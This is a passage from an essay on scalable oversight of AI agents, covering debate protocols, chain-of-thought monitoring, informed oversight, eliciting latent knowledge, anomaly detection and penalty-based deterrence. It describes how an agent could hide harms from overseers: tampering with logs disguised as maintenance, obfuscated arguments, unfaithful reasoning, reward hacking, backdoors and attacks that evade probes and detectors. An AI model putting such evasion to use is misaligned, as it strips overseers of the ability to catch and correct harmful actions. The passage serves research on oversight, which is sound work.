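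The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to check, although no person took part in the training. By the end, the helpful solutions were as legible as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. Sneaky solutions from later rounds were harder for people to catch, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

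The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax. A developer who insists on checkable solutions therefore gives up some correct ones. This is a small, measured example of the loss that worried Christiano. The researchers suggest that separating the model's own reasoning from the proof it shows the reader might avoid this loss.

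The method also depends on the gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The problems also all had known answers, whereas the overseer of a network has no answer key to check the agent's explanations against.

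### A second agent that looks for faults

Christiano told the commenter that one could take the idea of hints "all the way to debate", which answers his first objection by rewarding someone else for criticising the action. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents against each other in a zero-sum game. Given a question or a proposed action, the agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the first agent proposes to tamper with the logs and calls it maintenance, the second can win by showing the judge which records would disappear.

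The judge doesn't have to understand the whole action. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The pull request's author traces the calculation, and the critic disputes only the step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge has to check only a version number.

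This narrowing is powerful in theory. Suppose one step in a million-step argument is wrong. If the critic can always tell which half contains the mistake, the debate reaches it in 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, debate could let a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

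### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Perfect play requires the critic to know where the mistake is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew less physics than the debaters. They found fixes for several ways debaters could cheat, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant. For AI debaters, their fix is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent ask that copy what the statement meant.

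Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the faulty step. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller ones that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors because it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater knows that at least one of these reasons is false, but would have to solve a factoring problem that is too hard for anyone to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments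 of that form. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like the ones an honest expert would give.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the error. The other 98 per cent of the time, the judge sees only correct steps, just as in an honest argument. Random checks work better when an argument can tolerate some errors. If the conclusion is false only when at least 200 steps are wrong, the same 20 checks would expose a false conclusion about 99 per cent of the time.

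A judge who can't tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones can apply the rejection rule and refuse both, which is safe but loses the honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check. They expect the same difficulty in iterated amplification, where the agent may split a question into smaller ones that its assistants don't know how to answer.

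Debate also does little about Christiano's second objection. An experienced physicist may know that an approach is wrong because it feels messier than the ones that have worked before. That feeling may justify the physicist's confidence, but it doesn't provide steps the judge can inspect. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of far more claims than the expert could prove to a layperson.

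### Letting the critic be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate is an attempt to remove the reward for obfuscation by no longer requiring the critic to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. She breaks it down further, and Bob estimates the new parts, which together imply a new probability for that subclaim. If the probability moves in the direction she named, her score rises by the size of the change. Otherwise, it falls by that amount. At the last level, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimate.

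Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, all of which must be true. One is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the culprit. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while giving the argument as a whole no chance at all. If Alice bets that one of his estimates is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

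0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so hiding the flaw has earned her nothing. Alice also receives an initial reward that depends on whether Bob finds her answer plausible, which means that a wrong answer he doubts earns her little.

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on each of ten true subclaims. The protocol therefore has to assume a property called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong when each subclaim has an *ε* chance of being wrong. For example, if a conclusion needs all five of its subclaims to be true, and each has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong up to 15 per cent of the time, so *ρ* is 5. If it needs only a majority of the five to be true, it fails only when at least three are wrong together, which can happen at most 5 per cent of the time, so *ρ* is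 5/3.

The main theorem has two parts. If the argument has *d* levels, an honest Alice can earn an average of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average to at most

(share of her answers that are correct) / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

where *η* can be as small as the designers like if Bob has enough computing power. An Alice who earns nearly the honest amount must therefore be right nearly all the time. Stability also makes training cheaper. With five subclaims at each of five levels, a critic who picked subclaims at random would need about 5⁵ = 3,125 debates to find a single flaw. If *ρ* is 2, the corresponding figure for prover-estimator debate is about 2⁵ = 32, leaving constants aside.

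The first part of the theorem, which guarantees that honesty is rewarded, assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable. If either assumption fails, Alice may lose with a correct answer, but Bob can still stop her from gaining from wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. This applies the rejection rule to arguments instead of actions. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those parts of an argument to a proof checker.

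The safety guarantee also depends on other assumptions. The human judgements at the last level have to be right, so a systematic human error would undermine the guarantee. Training has to reach an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob finds the best reply to it. Bob's computation also grows with a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find him.

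The theorem's first published version defined stability in a way that made the proof fail, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error.

### How judges have done

Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer. Consultancy is close to the commenter's original proposal, since the judge gets an explanation from only one side. In the usual version, the researchers assign the expert an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time.

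Consultancy has a poor record. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Among judges who started with mainstream views, 22.9 per cent switched from a right answer to a wrong one after consultancy, compared with 8.6 per cent after a debate. When these judges were wrong both before and after, consultancy was also more likely than debate to have made them more confident.

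Making an expert defend the wrong answer half the time may be an unfair test of explanations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by letting a model argue for its own solution and a critic decide whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles.

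Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising a combined measure of how well the judge recognised right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from a drop in false approvals of 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. The rejection rule can't do this by itself, because it also rejects more good actions when it reduces false approvals. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

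The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge accepted the critic's opinion without testing it, checking the solution much less often than it did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues accept that five pairs can't establish a general law. A computer could also verify the answers to their tasks, which made the experiment possible but leaves open whether critics help as much when nobody can verify the answer.

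People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

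The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. After consultancy it changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When several people judged the same debate and their answers were combined by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These are real improvements, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have given 50 per cent. An overseer who decides four cases in ten wrongly would be far too unreliable for the dam.

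Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, although that drop could be due to chance. These results raise a concern for iterated amplification, in which AI assistants would do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues also report that what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

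All of these judges assessed debates between models that had not been trained to win them. Training could make debaters more honest or just more persuasive. Carro and colleagues cite two early results from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

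### Reading the agent's own reasoning

The explanations discussed so far were written for a reader. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text is part of how the model works out what to do, so it may contain reasons that the model would leave out of an explanation meant to win approval.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They argued that on hard enough tasks, a model has to write down its reasoning because it uses the text as working memory. A model that plans something complicated and harmful may therefore have to plan it in words an overseer can read. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write down its intentions, but it doesn't have to.

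"Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning fragile. More training on outcomes could make the reasoning drift away from readable language, and future models might reason without words at all. Developers could also make the reasoning less reliable as evidence by rewarding reasoning that looks good. This last risk is a serious problem for the proposal that the overseer score both the action and the rationale. If the rationale is the model's chain of thought, scoring it gives the model a reason to hide things, the same one Saunders described. An overseer who wants honest evidence from the reasoning should probably leave it out of the reward and score a separate explanation instead.

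Even reasoning that nobody has scored can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. The questions may have been easy enough that the model didn't need to write the hint down, which would fit the distinction Korbak and colleagues draw.

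The chain of thought is therefore better evidence against an action than for it. If the agent writes that it wants to hide something, the overseer has a strong reason to reject the action. If the agent writes nothing suspicious, the overseer's confidence should depend on how often a harmful aim would have shown up in the reasoning. Suppose one proposal in 100 has a harmful aim, and such aims show up 80 per cent of the time. Ignoring false alarms, a proposal with clean reasoning then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful. If harmful aims show up only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is about 0.8 per cent, only slightly lower than the 1 per cent chance before reading the reasoning.

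That rate can change from one model to the next, so a check that worked on an older model may not work as well on its successor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, that monitorability had fallen.

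## Whether the overseer can learn everything the agent knows

An explanation or chain of thought gives the overseer only what the agent has put into words. Christiano's alternative to the rejection rule is to give the overseer everything the agent knows about how good its action is, including what the agent would not have mentioned.

In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that supports its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that people can't understand. An overseer who knew what the AI knew about the accelerator could judge the design, instead of having to refuse it or try it to see what happens.

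### When a high score means a good action

Christiano's 2016 post "Adequate oversight" is about when an agent that maximises its overseer's estimate also does what is best as far as the agent can tell. A short derivation shows that this holds if the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

Let *U(a)* be the true worth of an action *a*. Let *I* be everything the agent knows when it chooses, and *J* everything the overseer knows when it gives the score. The overseer's score is its best estimate of the action's worth:

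*R(a)* = E[ *U(a)* | *J* ]

The agent can't be sure what the score will be, so it picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it knows:

E[ *R(a)* | *I* ] = E[ E[ *U(a)* | *J* ] | *I* ]

If *J* includes everything in *I*, the right-hand side reduces to

E[ *U(a)* | *I* ]

which is the agent's own estimate of the action's worth. The agent therefore ranks actions by expected score exactly as it would rank them by expected worth. Statisticians call the last step the law of iterated expectations. It means that nobody can predict which way a better-informed person's estimate will differ from their own. For example, if the agent thinks a software patch has a 70 per cent chance of working, and the overseer will test the patch and score it 1 or 0, the agent expects a score of 0.7.

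The derivation assumes that the overseer and the agent start from the same beliefs and reason well from their evidence, and that training produces an agent that maximises its expected score. But it doesn't require the overseer to know every consequence of an action, because the agent can't choose an action for an effect that neither of them knows about.

### Why a cleverer overseer may still not know enough

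In "The informed oversight problem", also from 2016, Christiano pointed out that an overseer can be much more capable than the agent and still lack something the agent knows. His example is plagiarism. Suppose the agent can either write an original story worth 0.6 or copy one from an obscure book. The copied story would be worth 0.9 if it were original, but as a copy it is worth nothing. The overseer hasn't read the book and thinks that 5% of stories this good are copies, so it scores the story at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This is higher than 0.6, so the agent copies. Even if the overseer writes better than the agent and has read a hundred times as many books, it can't catch the copy unless it has read the book the story came from.

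The same post includes a more abstract puzzle about strings and a function that each party can evaluate only a limited number of times. Arbital gives a version that uses SHA-256, a function that turns any string into a 256-bit fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the string from it. The overseer wants a string that is *not* the fingerprint of any short string beginning with 111. An honest agent picks its string at random, which almost certainly works. A cheating agent picks a short string beginning with 111 and submits its fingerprint.

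The agent can cheat by evaluating the function once. If it added 100 bits, an overseer who wants to catch it by trial and error may have to try about 10³⁰ strings. At a trillion strings a second, that would take some 40 billion years, and an overseer a thousand times faster would still need some 40 million. But an overseer who learns which bits the agent added can confirm the cheating immediately.

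A comment on the Arbital article explains why asking the agent for a justification won't work here. In the puzzle, a short proof can show that a string is bad but not that it is good, and only an agent that cheated has that proof. If the overseer instead wanted strings that are such fingerprints, an honest agent could prove its case by revealing the bits it had added. The commenter expects realistic cases to have many arguments for and against an action, so the difficulty is getting the arguments against it.

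In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests deterring the agent with rare but enormous penalties. The overseer guesses at random what the agent might be hiding, such as which books it copied from, and punishes it if the guess exposes a deception. If the cheating agent adds 20 bits of hidden information, a random guess has about a one in a million chance of being right. A penalty of 2 million then reduces the agent's reward by about 2 on average, enough to outweigh a gain of 1 from cheating. With 100 bits, however, the penalty would have to be over 10³⁰, and the overseer would almost certainly never impose it during training. An agent that learns only from the rewards it receives would therefore not learn to avoid cheating.

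The overseer could also look inside the agent while it chooses and see it add the bits or recall the book. But according to Arbital, the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind works, and a method that made only weak assumptions about this would be better.

### Universality

Christiano's later *Towards formalizing universality* defines the property an overseer needs in order to know everything the agent knows. He calls this property ascription universality and considers his definition preliminary.

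The definition compares an overseer *A* with a computation *C*, which could be the agent or the whole process that trained it. No fixed overseer can match every possible computation, so *A* may depend on *C*, written *A[C]*. In the idealised version, the overseer gets more resources when *C* is more complex. In the practical version, it can also use *C* as a hint, for instance by inspecting a neural network's internal activity and training data.

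We find out what *A* believes by asking it. We can't rely on this for *C*, which might not answer honestly, or at all. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to *C*. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position. But the method of ascription must not itself supply the knowledge it ascribes. A program that always prints "yes" doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer when asked.

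Beliefs here are expectations, or best estimates of quantities. Write 𝔼¹ for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for those ascribed to the agent, and 𝔼 for our own. The overseer dominates the agent, from our point of view, if

𝔼[ *X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ] = 𝔼[ 𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) ]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is our best estimate of *X* after somebody tells us Φ. The right side is what we then expect the overseer's estimate to be. The two must match whatever we learn about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, so hearing the agent's opinion never gives us a reason to depart from the overseer's.

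Suppose ten coins are tossed, and let *X* be the number of heads. The overseer has seen nine of the coins, six of them heads, and estimates 6 + 0.5 = 6.5. The agent has seen only the tenth coin, which is heads, and estimates 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. If we know which coins each has seen and hear both estimates, we can work out that there are seven heads, so we no longer accept the overseer's 6.5. So the overseer doesn't dominate the agent, even though it has nine times as much evidence. If the overseer also looks at the tenth coin, it estimates 7, the agent's estimate adds nothing, and the overseer dominates the agent.

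If dominance holds for all the agent's beliefs, the overseer can score actions safely. Suppose the agent chooses *a* over *b* because the overseer gave *a* the higher score. The overseer then expects *a* to be better, and we must expect the same because we trust its beliefs over the agent's and our own. An exchange under the post gives the example of an agent that designs a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control. If the agent's beliefs imply that the backdoor will work, a universal overseer knows about the backdoor.

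Dominance only means that *we* don't expect the agent to trick the overseer, so the guarantee is relative to our beliefs. Christiano thinks this is good enough. In his view, people worry about the agent only because they have an argument that something will go wrong, and universality would defeat that argument. But the definition also requires the overseer to know every fact we know, even a random number somebody has just thought of. He regards this as a defect and hopes a better definition will remove it.

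Searching through enough agents may also turn up one that tricks the overseer. Christiano proposes making the overseer universal with respect to the whole process, including the search. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a similar reason for looking beyond the finished agent. Training might search for ways to betray the overseer and store the results in the agent as something like a table of responses. It would be hard to ascribe a plan to a table, so the overseer would need the information available to the search.

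### Heuristics the overseer can't ignore

According to Christiano, an overseer cannot meet this standard by ignoring any reasoning it doesn't understand. Suppose a computation searches through simple programs, finds one that labels past images well, and runs it on a new image. The program's success on past images gives us reason to believe what it implies about the new one. If the overseer ignores this evidence, we will sometimes trust the agent over the overseer, so dominance fails.

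The overseer can often easily learn that a heuristic works. If a heuristic gives 90 per cent confidence to one of two answers each time and is right in 90 cases out of 100, that record is about 10¹⁶ times as probable under the heuristic's predictions as under coin-tossing. It is harder to work out what the rest of the heuristic's workings imply. *Towards formalizing universality* considers several kinds of heuristic.

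An overseer can fairly easily learn what a heuristic knows if the heuristic reasons by ordinary deduction. The heuristic might start from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer follows the deductions, finds that the axioms predict past observations well, and concludes by Bayes' theorem that they are probably true. It can then work out everything else they imply.

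Suppose the heuristic simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The simulation may determine whether Alice is angry, but it doesn't contain the word "angry". The overseer needs a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people, which Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis. It can search for one and test it against what it already knows about the room.

In Christiano's hardest worked example, a heuristic predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Among the tables that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the one with the largest value of a quantity called the determinant. One entry is the forecast. The others might encode accurate beliefs about other things, but nobody knows what each row stands for. An explanation of why the method works may be much harder to find than the method, and some good methods may have no clean explanation.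 The overseer would have to guess what the rows mean and check whether that guess explains both the constraints and the successful forecasts. Christiano hopes this takes little more work than finding the heuristic did, but he calls the discussion pretty speculative.

He worries about methods that "just work", but is more optimistic about methods an agent has designed by reasoning. If the agent has good grounds for thinking its new method will work, an overseer who already knows what the agent knows will have those grounds too.

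### The reverse-engineering objection

Wei Dai asked whether this amounts to reverse engineering the model, and argued that if it does, iterated amplification can't be competitive. If the overseer understands everything the model is doing, and training changes the model by small steps in the direction the overseer prefers, then the overseer is in effect writing a program by hand from a random starting point. Programmers who could write code however they liked would do better, and even they can't match machine learning on the tasks it is good at, which is why people use it.

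Christiano replied that the overseer has to understand what facts the model knows, which is narrower than fully understanding what it does. He gave the example of linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight-line formula to data. A regression on 10,000 sales of flats might show that an extra square metre adds £2,000 to the price. Someone who has the data and the formula knows everything the regression knows, although they could hardly have chosen the best coefficients by hand.

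I think this defeats Wei Dai's argument in its general form, because it shows that an overseer can share a model's knowledge without being able to write the model. Training finds the answer, and the overseer only has to read it. But linear regression is easy to read because somebody gave each coefficient a meaning in advance. Large neural networks don't come with such labels, and the table of stock-market numbers shows how much work it might take to supply them. Christiano aims for an idealised overseer with *k* times the budget, where *k* is a constant, to dominate a similar system with the original budget. Developers might well accept a *k* of 3, but nobody has shown that any constant is enough.

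### Whether supervising AIs keep up with planning AIs

If people can't read a large network, other AI systems might do it for them. In December 2022, Christiano debated this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour imagined one AI that makes plans and another that helps people evaluate them. At first, the people and their AI assistant can judge plans up to a day long. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful long plan, which they approve because they can't predict its effects that far ahead.

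Christiano asked how the planner had acquired this ability and why the supervisor hadn't acquired it the same way. Neither has practiced with plans that last for years. Alfour suggested that the planner might try ten techniques it found on the internet and find that only the tenth works. But in the design Christiano had in mind, the supervisor sees the results of all ten attempts. The planner and supervisor are two outputs of a single model, trained on the same data. People score the plans with the supervisor's help, and score the supervisor on how accurately it answers questions about the plans' effects.

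Alfour also worried that the planner would come to rely on notes, tools and other programs until most of the thinking happened outside the model. Christiano compared this to people's use of computers and thought the worry didn't explain why alignment would be hard. He argued that if the planner can't keep the larger system aligned, there must be some reason alignment is hard, and that reason should apply to the original model too. They agreed that a model and its tools together could disempower people without anything inside the model representing this. They disagreed about how soon this would matter, and whether the AI systems available by then could deal with it.

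Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well oversight works when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They modelled oversight as a game between unequal players and gave each player an Elo score, as in chess. They estimated that, even with the best number of intermediate overseers, oversight of a system rated 400 points higher in general ability would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, but only 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent in a wargame.

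These poor odds count against any plan that relies on weaker models to supervise much stronger ones. They are less relevant to Christiano's design, in which the supervisor is as capable as the planner because it is the same model. He was concerned that the planner might use a fact about the world that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A year earlier, ARC had turned this concern into a research problem in "Eliciting latent knowledge" (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. Part of the system, called the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system looks for actions whose predicted video would satisfy the people watching.

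People who check the predicted video are usually satisfied because the diamond is still there. But some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. To predict that video, the predictor probably has to work out what happens to the diamond, so the system contains the information that the diamond is gone even though the video doesn't show it.

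The predictor was trained to predict video, not to answer questions about what it knows, so the overseer can't just ask it. ARC proposes to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers for cases they can judge. ARC hopes the reporter will learn to translate what the predictor knows into English.

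Unfortunately, another kind of reporter, which ARC calls a human simulator, gives the same answers in training. It predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Where people can judge correctly, it gives the same answers as the honest translator. Where the thief has left a picture, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, while the honest translator answers that it is gone.

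Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. If people label 10,000 cases and mislabel 50 because of a misleading picture, the human simulator, which predicts what people would answer, matches all 10,000 labels. The honest translator, which reports what the agent knows, matches only 9,950. Training therefore favours the simulator, which is useless to an overseer because it only repeats what the overseer already believes.

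The report describes many ways to favour the translator, such as using AI assistants to improve the labels or penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, ARC found a conceivable situation in which training would still produce the human simulator. Penalising complicated reporters fails, for example, if the predictor represents the world in terms so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. In early 2022 ARC held a competition for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody had a complete solution.

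ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it could imagine one plausible failure. Its counterexamples show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but we need experiments to learn how an ordinary network would behave.

### Experiments on what models know

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activity of language models, without labeled examples. They searched that activity for a direction that assigned a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models.

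But many things besides truth are consistent in this way. In 2023 Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to each question. The method often found what Alice thought instead of what was true. ARC had feared a similar failure, in which a reporter describes somebody's beliefs about the world.

Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) had more success with labels. They trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity in prompts without Bob, and tested them on prompts with Bob. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, the best probe recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy that the quirk had removed, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in its training.

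So a model can give a false answer while its internal activity still contains the true one, and a simple probe can sometimes read it. This is encouraging, but the researchers made these models unreliable in a very regular way, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding the truth from a probe.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues went further in December 2025 with "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's internal activity. These are the nearest thing so far to ARC's reporter. They could recover facts that researchers had trained into a model but that were not in the text it was reading, and they did better than earlier methods on three of four tests. The researchers could check the answers because they had planted the facts, but with a real agent, the overseer would most need to trust the oracle's answers where it had no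 way to check them.

### Asking whether an action is good for the usual reasons

In a 2022 post for ARC on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano suggested that the overseer might not need a translation. He proposed checking whether an action looks good for the same reasons as earlier actions that really were good. The overseer has to know only whether the reasons differ, not what they are.

The method starts with cases where the overseer is confident that nobody tampered with anything. The overseer then needs an explanation, based on the predictor's internal workings, of why the predicted results look good in those cases. When a new action's predicted results also look good, the overseer checks whether the same explanation accounts for them, and flags the action if it does not.

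For example, suppose the vault has a camera, a scale and a laser, each of which reports 90 per cent of the time that the diamond is present. If the three were independent, they would all report it 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the time. In the trusted cases they all do so 90 per cent of the time. The predictor's representation of the diamond explains the extra agreement, because it drives all three readings. If a new action produces three good readings that don't depend on that representation, something else is making the sensors agree.

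This is much better than asking "Do I understand this action?" If the network agent invents an effective defence that nobody can follow, the logs look clean for the usual reason, which is that there were no intrusions. If the agent has tampered with the logs, they look clean for an unusual reason, even if the tampering resembles routine maintenance. So in principle, the overseer could accept Christiano's action X and still reject a hidden harm.

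It is hard to decide what counts as the same reason. "The camera shows a diamond because light from the vault reaches the lens" is true of the trusted cases and also of the thief's picture, so an explanation this loose would let the thief through. An explanation that mentions the colour of the lights would cause a false alarm whenever somebody changed a bulb. The trusted cases also have to be free of tampering, because otherwise tampering would count as one of the usual reasons.

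ARC has been trying to define precisely what an explanation of a network's behaviour is and to find such explanations automatically. It is still far from doing this for large language models, which have many billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC's researchers had not fully explained some of these networks.

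There is also a theoretical limit to what an overseer can detect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which an attacker changes a program so that it misbehaves on one secret, randomly chosen input, and a defender has to notice when that input arrives. The defender can do this efficiently for some simple kinds of program, but not for programs in general if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, because the attacker can scramble the program so that the change can't be found efficiently. Ordinary training probably doesn't scramble networks like this, but an overseer who wants a guarantee has to rule it out.

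Researchers have also tested cruder detectors, which measure how unusual a model's internal activity is without explaining it. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four sets of text problems in which several measurements all look good, either because the outcome was good or because something tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the problems but were far from perfect.

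Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector on their quirky models. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A typical detector with that score could catch about 85 per cent of bad cases if the overseer accepted false alarms on 10 per cent of good ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 involves tampering. Out of 100,000 actions, the detector would catch 85 of the 100 bad ones, miss the other 15, and flag about 10,000 good ones. The overseer would have to investigate more than a hundred actions for each case of tampering caught.

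David Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested many more detectors on quirky models in 2025. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the approach might already be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

The detectors also do much worse against someone trying to evade them. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model misbehave while its internal activity looked normal. Against probes that had caught every harmful case, their attacks often reduced detection to zero while still making the model comply 90 per cent of the time. They also trained models to have backdoors that evaded anomaly detectors. Training an agent on a detector's outputs would create similar pressure to evade it, so the overseer should probably keep those outputs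 out of the reward, as with the chain of thought, and use them only to decide which actions to block or investigate.

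## Penalising harm without understanding it

A detector that catches only some hidden harms may still protect the overseer, because the overseer can make the penalty for a caught harm very large. Suppose a harmful action brings the agent a gain *g* over its best honest action, the overseer recognises the harm with probability *d*, and the penalty is *P*. The agent expects to come out ahead by *g* − *dP*, so the penalty deters it only when

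*dP* > *g*

If the gain is 1 and the overseer recognises the harm one time in 100, the penalty has to be more than 100.

In this condition, *d* is the probability that the overseer recognises the particular harm the agent is considering. Suppose there are 100 ways to tamper with the network's logs, and the overseer always recognises 95 of them and never recognises the other five. If the agent can't tell which five they are, it faces an average *d* of 0.95, so a penalty of 1.1 outweighs a gain of 1. But an agent that can tell will use one of the five, for which *d* is zero. No penalty will deter it, because *dP* is then zero however large *P* is.

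Large penalties also cost the overseer some good actions. Suppose the overseer mistakes a good but unusual action for a harmful one with probability *f*, and this action is better than the ordinary alternative by *b*. The agent gives it up if *fP* is more than *b*. To deter the harm and keep the good action, the overseer needs a penalty between *g*/*d* and *b*/*f*. There is one only if

*d*/*f* > *g*/*b*

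A detector like the one Mallen and colleagues tried on their quirky models catches 85 per cent of bad cases and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of good ones, a ratio of 8.5. A penalty based on it could deter a harm without deterring a good action as long as *g* is less than 8.5 times *b*. But the ratio would probably fall during training as the agent learned to evade the detector.

### Forbidding what some check would expose

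Jeremy Bentham stated the same condition for criminal punishment in 1789, and Saunders quotes him in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. Saunders's scheme uses rare but enormous penalties. The overseer fixes a set of forbidden actions and makes the penalty for each inversely proportional to its chance of exposure.

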